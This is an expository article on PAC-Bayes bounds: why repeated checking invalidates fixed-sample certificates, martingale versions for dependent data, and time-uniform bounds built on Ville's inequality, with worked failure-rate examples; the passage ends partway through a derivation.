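# PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales and sequentially arriving data

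## What does a PAC-Bayes certificate promise, and why does repeated checking break it?

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that put an upper limit on how often a predictor will fail on new cases, based on how often it failed on cases already seen. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions, the prior and the posterior, whose names come from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published the first analysis of this kind in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards. In 2003, Olivier Catoni added a version with a short and very adaptable proof.

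A developer who has tested a system can use such a theorem to issue a numerical certificate, such as that the system fails on at most 4% of cases, at 95% confidence. The classical theorems assume that the sample size at which the test ends was chosen beforehand. But deployed systems keep producing outcomes, and an operator will want to recompute the certificate as they come in, which the classical theorems do not allow.

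### Loss, risk, prior and posterior

A predictor, written θ, can be anything from a simple rule to a neural network with particular weights. Its loss on a case is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a new case, which here is the probability of failure. We cannot observe the risk, but we can compute the empirical risk r(θ), the average loss over the n cases observed so far. We assume for now that these cases are independent draws from one unchanging source.

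If the developer picks a single predictor before seeing any data, the gap between its risk and its empirical risk is easy to bound. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of bounded independent quantities can stray from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), where log is the natural logarithm. With n = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this is 1.2 percentage points.

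Developers rarely work that way, because they use the data to choose the predictor. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, a predictor chosen for its low empirical risk is likely to look better than it is, so a valid bound must account for the selection.

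PAC-Bayes theory sets this penalty using two distributions over predictors. The prior π is fixed before any data arrive. The developer may choose the posterior ρ after seeing the data, by any method, not necessarily Bayes' rule. The penalty depends on how far ρ has moved from π, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(ρ‖π). This is the average, over predictors drawn from ρ, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability, and its unit is the nat. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior and infinite if the posterior puts weight on predictors the prior ruled out.

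If the prior treats M candidates as equally likely and the posterior settles on one of them, the KL divergence is log M. Five nats therefore correspond to picking one predictor out of about 148. In a similar example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 test cases and a best observed error of 26%, Alquier obtains an upper limit of 32.2% on the error rate at 95% confidence. Large neural networks have far more candidates to choose among, and for a long time the bounds on their error rates were above 100%, which is true of any predictor and so gives no information. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative bounds for practical networks in 2017.

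### Catoni's bound, read slowly

Let R(ρ) and r(ρ) stand for the risk and the empirical risk averaged over predictors drawn from ρ. For losses between 0 and 1, Catoni's theorem is as follows. Fix a prior π, a confidence parameter δ, a sample size n and a positive number λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ at once,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/λ.

The order of the phrases in the bound matters, as Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) explain in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*. Anything that comes before "with probability" must be fixed before the data arrive, while anything that comes after it may depend on them. The posterior comes after, so a developer may train on the same observations used in the bound, try a thousand posteriors and keep the best. The sample size comes before, so this is a fixed-time bound, valid at a single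 n chosen before seeing the data.

The 95% in a certificate with δ = 0.05 refers to how often the procedure gives a valid bound across repeated samples. If many developers each collected n observations and computed the bound, we would expect at most one in twenty to get a sample for which the inequality fails for some posterior. The 95% is not the probability that one system's risk is below the stated figure, given the data collected for it.

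The certificate bounds R(ρ), the failure rate of a randomised predictor that draws a fresh θ from the posterior for every new case. R(ρ) can be 2% even if the posterior gives 98% of its weight to predictors that never fail and 2% to predictors that always fail. Someone who draws one predictor and keeps using it therefore needs a different bound. Alquier proves one in which the logarithm of the posterior-to-prior ratio at the drawn θ replaces the KL divergence, and the probability accounts for the randomness of the draw as well as the data. Another option is to average the outputs of all the predictors into one. For convex losses, such as squared error, the averaged predictor does no worse than R(ρ), so the original bound still holds. The 0-or-1 failure score is not convex, so this argument does not apply to it.

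Raising the scale parameter λ makes the term λ/(8n) larger and the last term smaller, and their sum is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))). The sum is then √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), which is the Hoeffding margin with the KL divergence added inside the root. However, λ has to be fixed before seeing the data, and this value depends on the KL divergence, which is known only afterwards. The usual solution is to list m candidate values in advance, use whichever gives the smallest bound, and replace log(1/δ) with log(m/δ).

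The restriction to one sample size comes from the last step of the proof. For a single predictor, Hoeffding's inequality implies that exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) − λ²/(8n)) has an expected value of at most 1. Averaging over predictors drawn from the prior keeps the expected value at or below 1, provided the prior does not depend on the data, so that the order of the two averages can be swapped. An identity due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan then extends the result to every posterior simultaneously and introduces the KL divergence. It states that, for any function h of the predictor, the logarithm of the prior average of exp(h) equals the largest value, over all posteriors ρ, of the posterior average of h minus KL(ρ‖π). The last step is Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative random quantity with mean at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing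 by λ gives the theorem. Because this step applies Markov's inequality only to the quantity computed at sample size n, the guarantee does not cover the same quantity at n − 1 or n + 1.

### A running example

Suppose an operator codes each of a system's outcomes as 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The observed failure rate, averaged over the posterior, is 2%. The posterior lies 5 nats from the prior, and δ is 0.05. Since log(1/δ) = log 20 is about 3, the numerator in Catoni's bound is about 8 nats. If the developer guessed the 5 nats correctly in advance and chose λ to minimize the bound, λ is about 253, 800 and 2,529 at sample sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

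The certified failure rates are then 8.3%, 4.0% and 2.6%. At 1,000 observations the margin above the observed rate is 6.3 points. Of this, 3.9 points would remain even if the developer had fixed the predictor before the test, so that the bound needed no allowance for selection. The margin shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

### What peeking does

Suppose the operator computes the bound at 1,000 observations, again at 2,000, and so on, and publishes the certificate as soon as the bound falls below some target. The sample size is then a stopping time, a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far. The theorem requires an n that does not depend on the data, and Chugg and colleagues state that a fixed-time bound computed at a data-dependent sample size is invalid. This is the same selection problem as in Seldin's archer example, except that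 the operator is selecting among moments instead of predictors. The KL divergence in the bound accounts only for the choice of predictor, not for the choice of moment.

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because people running clinical trials want to see the results early. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their data while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a further question, 22 had no rule for when to stop.

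In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how often at least one test would come out positive if there were no real effect and a significance test at the 5% level were run after each new observation. Ludbrook reprinted part of their results in 2003 in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, and Pocock extended the calculation for normally distributed outcomes.

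| Number of 5% tests | False alarm at some point, normally distributed outcomes | False alarm at some point, 0-or-1 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

The right-hand column is closer to the running example, though it assumes a true rate of one half. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, re-created the column by simulation with 10,000 repetitions per entry and got 5.7%, 10.0%, 17.3% and 22.7%, close to the exact figures. The inflation starts lower for 0-or-1 outcomes because such data are coarse. Rejecting a fair coin at the 5% level takes at least six results, all identical, so the first five looks cannot produce a false rejection. Later tests also have false-rejection rates somewhat below their nominal 5%, but the effect of coarseness fades as the data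 grow.

Pocock's table has one more row: with infinitely many looks, the chance of a false alarm is 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem from the 1920s about how far random sums move from their mean. Let S be the sum of t independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. At any given t, its typical size is about √t, so a fixed-time 95% interval tolerates a deviation of 1.96√t. In the form of the theorem given in *A Quick and Dirty Finite Time Law of the Iterated Logarithm Result* (Koolen, 2017), the ratio of S to √(t log log t) comes arbitrarily close to √2 infinitely often and, in the limit, does not exceed it. S therefore repeatedly reaches about √(2 log log t) times √t. The multiplier √(2 log log t) grows without bound, so it eventually passes 1.96, or any other constant chosen for the interval, and the sum leaves the interval at some time with probability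 one.

"Sooner or later" can mean a long time. The multiplier passes 1.96 when t is near 920, but it has only reached 2.3 at a million observations. This is why the false alarm rate in the table rises quickly over the first ten looks and slowly after that.

Catoni's bound fails in the same way. With the posterior fixed and the best λ chosen for each n, the margin is a constant divided by √n, and by the law of the iterated logarithm the error eventually exceeds any such margin. In the running example, however, this is very unlikely to happen in practice. If the true failure rate were 4%, a sample of 10,000 with only 2% failures would be about ten standard deviations below the expected count, and the sum strays that far only at sample sizes no system will ever reach. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover a failure rate of one half, where outcomes vary most, so at 2% its margin is much wider than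 necessary, which offsets the effect of repeated checking. This gives an operator little reassurance, because the theorem no longer guarantees the stated 95%, and a developer would want to remove the extra width, since a certificate of 4% is a poor one for a system that fails on 2% of cases. As a bound is tightened to match the real variability of the data, its behaviour under repeated checking becomes more like that of the tests in the table.

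Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) observe in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that organisations running large online experiments often monitor results continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample, although this is well known to inflate error rates.

### Paying for every look separately

If the operator plans K looks, a simple repair is to use a fixed-time bound at each look with δ/K in place of δ. By the union bound, the chance that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so all K hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In Catoni's bound, log(1/δ) becomes log(K/δ), which adds log K nats to the numerator.

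With only a few checks, this loosens the certificate slightly. Twelve monthly checks add 2.5 nats and raise the certificate at 10,000 observations from 4.0% to 4.3%. But the operator must fix the number of checks and the sample size at each of them beforehand. An operator who wants to check after every observation, with no end date, can give the check at sample size t the share δ/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to exactly δ over all t from 1 onwards. The check at sample size t then adds log(t(t + 1)) nats, or roughly 2 log t, which keeps growing with t. The table gives the certified failure rates in the running example, with λ again at its best value for each check.

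| Observations | One look, planned in advance | Twelve planned looks | A look after each of the first 100,000 observations | A look after every observation, without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

At 100,000 observations, the open-ended version includes 23 nats for the repeated looks and 8 for everything else, and its margin above the observed 2% is about twice that of the single planned look. Chugg and colleagues judge naive union bounds over all time to fall short "theoretically, practically, and aesthetically". The practical objection depends on the user. Dividing δ among a dozen scheduled reviews takes simple arithmetic and loosens the bound only a little, but covering continuous monitoring this way loosens it considerably.

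Most of this correction is also unnecessary. Looks at 10,000 and 10,001 observations share all but one observation, so if one goes wrong, the other almost certainly does too. The union bound adds their failure probabilities as though the failures never coincided. For ten equally spaced looks, it sets each test's level at 0.5% to keep the overall level at 5%, but Pocock calculated that 1.06% per look is enough when outcomes are normally distributed. The excess correction grows over longer periods. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the excursions grow with log log t, which is 2.4 at 100,000 observations, while the union bound allows for log(t(t + 1)), which is 23. A bound valid at all times can't avoid the log log t, but its correction can be much smaller than the union bound's.

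### Fair games and unfair ones

To improve on the union bound, a method has to follow the history of the data as a whole rather than treat each check as a separate experiment. Probabilists do this with mathematical tools that come from gambling.

A bettor who doubts a claim that a system fails on 2% of cases could start with £1 and, before each new case, stake a tenth of their current money on a failure. A winning stake pays back fifty times its size, which is fair if the claim is true. After one case, the bettor has £5.90 if the system failed and £0.90 if it did not. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected amount is 0.02 × 5.90 + 0.98 × 0.90 = £1, the same as the starting amount.

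A filtration is the growing record of everything known at each time, which here is the list of past cases and their outcomes. A process is a martingale if its expected next value, given that record, equals its present value. The bettor's money is a martingale if the failure rate is exactly 2%. If the true rate is only 1%, the expected amount after the next case falls to £0.95. A process is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given the record, is at most its present value. The bettor may use past results to change the stake from case to case, and the money remains a martingale or supermartingale as long as each stake is set before the next outcome is known. The money also never drops below zero. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, Jean Ville's 1939 inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%.

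## How does PAC-Bayes work when each observation depends on the past?

A bettor's money can be a martingale even if the cases depend on one another. The game is fair as long as the chance of a failure on the next case, given the record so far, is the claimed 2%. In 2011, learning theorists used this property to extend PAC-Bayes bounds to dependent data.

Outcomes in deployment are often dependent. A user whose request fails may try again with a similar one, and a fault in a shared component can cause several failures in a row. Suppose a system fails on 10% of cases straight after a failure and on 1.8% of all others, which gives a long-run failure rate of about 2%. Catoni's theorem assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to this system.

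In 2010, Liva Ralaivola and co-authors handled dependence by splitting the sample into subsets of independent, or nearly independent, observations. This reduces the effective sample size to the number of subsets. Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) point out in *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* that the method also fails when each step depends on the whole history. They were studying bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the result of that action. The learner must therefore reweight each result by how likely it was to pick that action. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) then derived inequalities for martingales in general in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*.

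### Conditional risk

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss of predictor θ on case i. Its conditional risk Rᵢ(θ) is the expected value of that loss given all earlier cases. In the example above, the conditional risk is 10% after a failure and 1.8% otherwise. The difference Zᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ) has mean zero given the past, no matter how the cases depend on one another. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and the running sum Mₙ(θ) of the Zᵢ(θ) is a martingale. Dividing Mₙ(θ) by n gives the average conditional risk over the n cases minus the empirical risk, so an upper limit on Mₙ(θ) gives one on the average conditional risk.

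If the conditional risk never changes, this average equals the ordinary risk R(θ). Otherwise, the certificate bounds the average failure probability over the n cases already seen, and the next case may be riskier than that average.

Each predictor has its own martingale, and these martingales can depend on each other because they are all computed from the same observations. The inequalities allow any such dependence. They also allow uncountably many predictors, for which a union bound would be useless.

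### The exponential bound for one predictor

Catoni's proof began with Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account only of the range of the losses. The best known of the martingale results, the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein inequality, takes account of their variance instead. It starts from an elementary fact:

eˣ ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x² for every x ≤ 1.

This holds because (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² increases with x and reaches e − 2, about 0.718, at x = 1.

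Now suppose that every difference Zᵢ(θ) lies between −B and B, where B = 1 for failure scores. Choose a scale parameter λ between 0 and 1/B, so that x = λZᵢ(θ) is at most 1, and take the expected value given the past. The term λZᵢ(θ) has mean zero and drops out, which leaves

E[exp(λZᵢ(θ)) | past] ≤ 1 + (e − 2)λ²E[Zᵢ(θ)² | past] ≤ exp((e − 2)λ²E[Zᵢ(θ)² | past]).

The last step uses 1 + y ≤ eʸ. For a conditional risk of 2% and λ = 0.4, the left side is 1.0014 and the right side is 1.0023, so the bound is only slightly loose.

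Let Vₙ(θ) be the sum of the conditional variances E[Zᵢ(θ)² | past] over the n cases. For 0-or-1 losses each term is Rᵢ(θ)(1 − Rᵢ(θ)), so a system with a steady failure rate of 2% has a cumulative variance of 196 over 10,000 cases. Dividing each exponential by its bound and multiplying the results gives

E[exp(λMₙ(θ) − (e − 2)λ²Vₙ(θ))] ≤ 1.

We can check this by first taking the expected value of the last factor, given everything before it. This conditional expected value is at most 1, so removing the factor cannot lower the overall expected value. The same argument, which does not require the cases to be independent, then removes the factor for case n − 1, and so on back to the first case.

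### From one predictor to every posterior

The next step extends the result from one predictor to all posteriors at once, using the Donsker–Varadhan identity. Write E_π and E_ρ for averages over predictors drawn from the prior and the posterior. For any function h of the predictor, the half of the identity that the proof needs takes two lines:

log E_π[exp(h)] ≥ log E_ρ[exp(h) · π/ρ] = log E_ρ[exp(h − log(ρ/π))]

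≥ E_ρ[h − log(ρ/π)] = E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π).

The first line rewrites the prior average as a posterior average, dropping any predictors with zero posterior weight. The second uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Both lines become equalities if the posterior is proportional to π · exp(h), which gives the other half of the identity.

If we choose one of 148 equally weighted candidates, the inequality reduces to the fact that the average of exp(h) over the candidates is at least 1/148 of its value at any one of them.

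Seldin and colleagues stress that this inequality is deterministic, holding for every data set and every posterior. Only the prior average therefore needs a probabilistic bound, which a single use of Markov's inequality provides. They set h(θ) = λMₙ(θ) − (e − 2)λ²Vₙ(θ). As in Catoni's proof, the prior average of exp(h) has expectation at most 1, so it stays below 2/δ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The same argument applies to −Mₙ, with the remaining δ/2 as its failure probability.

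The result is their Theorem 7. Fix n, a prior π, δ and a λ of at most 1/B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ at once,

|Mₙ(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/λ + (e − 2)λVₙ(ρ),

where Mₙ(ρ) and Vₙ(ρ) are averages over predictors drawn from ρ. A failure-rate certificate needs only the upper side, for which log(1/δ) can replace log(2/δ).

### Why λ needs a grid

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/((e − 2)Vₙ(ρ))), where it equals

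2√((e − 2)Vₙ(ρ)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))).

As in Catoni's bound, this value depends on the posterior, so it is not known in advance. Here it also depends on the cumulative variance, which is random because the conditional risks depend on the outcomes of earlier cases. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the same difficulty with a later martingale bound.

With a posterior 5 nats from the prior, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 0.25 for a failure rate of 2% and 0.07 for a failure rate of 50%. If the posterior were 50 nats from the prior, the best λ at a 2% failure rate would be 0.62. If λ is too large or too small by a factor of s, the bound is multiplied by (s + 1/s)/2. The bound is 25% larger when λ is off by a factor of two, and about five times as large when λ is off by a factor of ten.

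One way to set λ is to guess the cumulative variance before seeing the data, as Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) did in the first version of the inequality, in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*. Theorem 8 in the later paper replaces the guess with a grid of candidate values and a union bound over them.

The grid only has to cover values that could turn out to be best. The KL divergence is at least zero and the cumulative variance at most B²n, so the best λ is never below √(log(2/δ)/((e − 2)n))/B. It may not exceed 1/B, because of the condition x ≤ 1. The grid starts at the lower limit, multiplies by a constant c > 1 at each step, and ends with 1/B itself. The number of values is

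ν = ⌈log(√((e − 2)n/log(2/δ)))/log c⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

|Mₙ(ρ)| ≤ (1 + c)√((e − 2)Vₙ(ρ)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2ν/δ))),

provided that the best λ, computed with log(2ν/δ) in place of log(2/δ), is at most 1/B. If the variance is too small for that, the bound is 2B(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2ν/δ)).

At n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the lower limit is 0.023. With c = e, the grid is 0.023, 0.062, 0.167, 0.455 and 1. These five values add log 5, or 1.6 nats, and the leading factor rises from 2 to 3.7. With c = 1.1, there are 41 values, which add 3.7 nats, but the leading factor rises only to 2.1. The table gives the resulting margins for a posterior 5 nats from the prior and a cumulative variance of 196, which for now we treat as known.

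| | Ideal λ, not available in practice | c = e | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the grid | – | 5 | 41 |
| Nats added | 0 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Leading factor | 2 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Margin from the formula in Theorem 8 | 0.70 points | 1.42 points | 0.88 points |
| Margin from the best grid value | 0.70 points | 0.85 points | 0.84 points |

The last row shows that most of the coarse grid's apparent disadvantage comes from the formula. The proof picks a grid value between the ideal λ and c times the ideal, and then rounds up. A user can instead compute the bound of Theorem 7 at all five values, with log(2ν/δ) in place of log(2/δ), and keep the smallest result. Some grid value always lies within a factor √e of the ideal, so the leading factor is then at most 2.26, and the fine grid has almost no advantage.

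Grids of this kind are still common. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025), which covers sequences whose next state depends only on the present one, uses a finite grid with a union bound and calls the procedure "relatively standard". In *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025), Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund object that a grid does not reach the same rate as the ideal λ. They divide the possible values of the KL divergence into groups, choose the best λ for each group in advance, and apply the union bound to the groups. Their bounds reach the ideal rate, but the running example has little to gain from this because its five-value grid adds only 1.6 nats.

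Experiments suggest that even a single value of λ can be enough. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of setting λ in a Bernstein bound: a grid, a value estimated from half of the data, and a value fixed in advance. To their surprise, the fixed value gave the best bounds. When the sample was large enough for the bound to be informative, the bound changed little with λ near its minimum, as the factor (s + 1/s)/2 would suggest. Estimating λ from half the data leaves only the other half for the bound, which widens the margin by a factor of about √2.

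### Using ranges or a constant failure rate instead

Flynn and colleagues show that the same steps turn any suitable upper bound on a quantity's exponential moment into a PAC-Bayes bound.

The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality is the martingale form of Hoeffding's inequality, and replaces the variance with the range. If Zᵢ lies in an interval from αᵢ to βᵢ, Seldin and colleagues obtain

|Mₙ(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/λ + (λ/8)Σ(βᵢ − αᵢ)².

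Given the past, a failure score can only be 0 or 1, so the interval for each predictor has length 1 and the sum is n. Keeping only the upper side, dividing by n and rescaling λ gives exactly Catoni's bound, with the average conditional risk in place of the risk. Dependence therefore does not loosen the bound here. The certificate of 4.0% at 10,000 observations also holds for the system whose failures come in runs, but there it limits the average conditional risk.

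The range stays the same even when failures are rare, so the Hoeffding–Azuma bound can be loose. In the earlier example, with a conditional risk of 2% and λ = 0.4, the bound on the exponential is 1.0202, while the true value is 1.0014. The advantage of using ranges is that they are known beforehand, so the best λ depends on the data only through the KL divergence.

A third version does not use λ. Let kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) be the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with failure probabilities p and q. Suppose n independent cases each fail with probability b, and let k be the number of failures. Multiplying exp(n kl(k/n‖b)) by the probability of exactly k failures cancels b and leaves the probability of exactly k failures when the failure rate is k/n, which is at most 1. The expected value of exp(n kl(k/n‖b)) is the sum of these products over the n + 1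 possible values of k, so it is at most n + 1.

To carry this over to martingales, Seldin and colleagues prove a comparison lemma. Take losses between 0 and 1 whose conditional means are fixed numbers. The expected value of any convex function of these losses is at most what it would be for independent 0-or-1 outcomes with the same means. With the change of measure and Markov's inequality, this gives

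kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log((n + 1)/δ))/n.

The kl bound requires each predictor's conditional risk to be constant, so it does not apply to the example with 10% and 1.8%. For 0-or-1 losses, this condition means that each predictor's outcomes must be independent, because a failure that has the same probability whatever happened before is independent of the past. The extension is therefore useful mainly for graded losses, whose spread can depend on the past while their mean stays fixed. Where the kl bound applies, it is often the tightest. Flynn and colleagues found that it gave the best guarantees of the bounds they compared in their bandit experiments.

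### The unobserved variance

The margins in the grid table are based on an assumed cumulative variance of 196. An operator cannot observe this variance because it is computed from the same conditional risks that the certificate is supposed to bound. The Bernstein bound therefore gives a usable certificate only when combined with a separate bound on the variance.

The range always gives a bound on the variance, which is at most 1/4 for a 0-or-1 outcome. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) substitutes a bound of this kind for the variance and finds that the result matches Hoeffding–Azuma up to minor constants and logarithmic factors. In the running example, the substitution gives a certificate of 4.4%, slightly worse than the 4.0% from Hoeffding–Azuma. The variance form is better only if there is reason to believe the variance is small.

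For failure scores the data can supply that reason. The conditional variance Rᵢ(1 − Rᵢ) is at most Rᵢ, so the cumulative variance is at most the sum of the conditional risks. Putting this sum into the upper side of Theorem 7 and solving for it gives

average conditional risk ≤ (r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λn))/(1 − (e − 2)λ).

Every term on the right-hand side is observable. With the five-value grid, log(5/δ) replaces log(1/δ), and λ = 0.167 gives the best result. The table compares the certificates for an observed failure rate of 2%, a posterior 5 nats from the prior, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05.

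| Bound | Choice of λ | Conditional risk may vary | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding–Azuma | Best value guessed in advance | Yes | 4.0% |
| Bernstein, variance of 1/4 per case | Best value guessed in advance | Yes | 4.4% |
| Bernstein, variance limited by the risk | Five-value grid | Yes | 2.9% |
| kl | None needed | No | 2.9% |

For rare failures, the Bernstein bound with this substitution is therefore about as good as the kl bound, and it still holds when failures come in runs. The substitution relies on the loss being between 0 and 1. Losses that can take large values need some other limit on the variance.

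### One sample size

The grid also depends on n, which sets its lower limit. With c = e, the grid has four values at 1,000 observations, five at 10,000 and eight at a million. The penalty grows slowly, from 1.4 to 2.1 nats, but the values shift as n changes. An operator who knows the maximum sample size could build the grid for that maximum. In a deployment with no end date, the lower limit falls towards zero, so no finite grid covers every value that might be needed.

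Theorems 7 and 8 are fixed-time bounds, even with a suitable grid. In the bandit paper, Seldin and colleagues state a version that holds for all sample sizes at once, with a value of λ set beforehand for each. They assign sample size t a share δ/(t(t + 1)) of the failure probability, the same division used for open-ended looks in the running example. This adds 2 log(t + 1) nats, or 18.4 at 10,000 observations. With a cumulative variance of 196 and the ideal λ in both cases, the margin grows from 0.70 to 1.24 points.

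Later authors avoided this crude union bound. Akshay Balsubramani proved a Bernstein-type version that holds simultaneously at all sufficiently late times, and Chugg and colleagues extended their own time-uniform bounds to martingale difference sequences. The exponential quantity in the Bernstein proof, exp(λMₙ(θ) − (e − 2)λ²Vₙ(θ)), is already suited to time-uniform results because it is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. Like Catoni's bound, Theorem 7 is limited to one sample size only because its proof uses Markov's inequality.

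## How can one bound hold at every time at once?

If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, and it extends to all times the limit that Markov's inequality gives at a single fixed time. Replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's makes many fixed-time PAC-Bayes bounds time-uniform, without loosening them at the sample size for which λ was chosen.

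### Ville's inequality

Let N₀, N₁, N₂, … be a nonnegative supermartingale with N₀ = 1, such as the money of a bettor who starts with £1 and never borrows. Let τ be the first time the process reaches 1/δ, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Suppose a second bettor makes the same bets but quits at time τ and keeps the money.

Quitting cannot make the game favourable. Whether the cautious bettor is still playing after t cases depends only on the record up to that point. If they have quit, their money no longer changes, and if they have not, its expected change is at most zero. Their money is therefore also a supermartingale, and its expected value at any time t is at most 1. If τ ≤ t, they hold at least 1/δ at time t, and otherwise they hold at least nothing. Hence

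1 ≥ E[cautious bettor's money at time t] ≥ (1/δ) · P(τ ≤ t),

which gives P(τ ≤ t) ≤ δ. This limit is the same for every t. As t grows, the event τ ≤ t expands to the event that the process ever reaches 1/δ, so the probability of that event is at most δ as well.

A union bound sums the probabilities of failure at each time, so a data sequence on which the PAC-Bayes bound fails a thousand times is counted a thousand times. The stopping argument counts only the first failure in each sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many times the bound is checked.

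The process has to be nonnegative. A gambler with unlimited credit who stakes £1 on each toss of a fair coin will eventually reach £20 with probability one, even though the balance is a martingale. The expected balance stays at its starting value because of large debts on the paths that have not yet reached £20.

### From one predictor to all of them

Chugg and colleagues give a four-step recipe. They start with a nonnegative supermartingale for each predictor, average these over the prior, change measure with the Donsker–Varadhan identity, and apply Ville's inequality. Their master theorem, Theorem 3.1, covers any process to which the recipe applies. Its simplest form is as follows.

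For every predictor θ, let Nₜ(θ) be a nonnegative supermartingale with N₀(θ) = 1. Fix a prior π and a confidence parameter δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all posteriors ρ at once,

E_ρ[log Nₜ(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

The time t now comes after "with probability", so it may depend on the data, just as the posterior may.

To prove the theorem, let Nₜ(π) be the average of Nₜ(θ) over predictors drawn from the prior. Given the record up to time t, the expected next value of this average is

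E[Nₜ₊₁(π) | past] = E_π[E[Nₜ₊₁(θ) | past]] ≤ E_π[Nₜ(θ)] = Nₜ(π).

The average is therefore itself a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The Donsker–Varadhan identity, with h(θ) = log Nₜ(θ), states that at each time

log Nₜ(π) = the largest value, over all posteriors ρ, of E_ρ[log Nₜ(θ)] − KL(ρ‖π).

Whenever Nₜ(π) is below 1/δ, the right-hand side is below log(1/δ) for every posterior, which proves the theorem. The developer can also use a different posterior at each time, because the inequality holds for all of them.

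The proof twice uses the fact that the prior does not depend on the data. One use is at the start, where the expected value of N₀(π) has to be at most 1. The other is in the first equality in the display above, which swaps the average over predictors with the expected value over the next case. This swap is valid only if the next case cannot change the weights.

In betting terms, the prior divides £1 among many bettors, one for each predictor, before play begins. Suppose one bettor stakes everything on heads in a fair coin toss and another stakes everything on tails. If a backer gives each of them 50p, he has exactly £1 after the toss. If he could choose the bettor after seeing the toss, he would always have £2, which no fair game allows. Fitting the prior to the data is like choosing the bettor after the toss. Priors that change during deployment need extra conditions to rule this out.

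The KL divergence accounts for splitting the £1 among bettors. If 148 bettors share it equally, one bettor's winnings alone can bring the shared fund to £20 only if that bettor would have turned a full £1 into £2,960. The natural logarithm of 2,960 is about 8, which matches the 8 nats in the running example.

Chugg and colleagues prove a slightly more general theorem, in which the quantity of interest must never exceed a supermartingale but need not be one itself. A second version, for data whose order carries no information, uses processes that run backwards in time.

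### Catoni's bound at all times

For losses between 0 and 1, the required supermartingale comes from Hoeffding's inequality. As before, let Zᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ) be the conditional risk of case i minus its loss. Fix a positive λ and define

Nₜ(θ) = exp(λZ₁(θ) − λ²/8) × … × exp(λZₜ(θ) − λ²/8).

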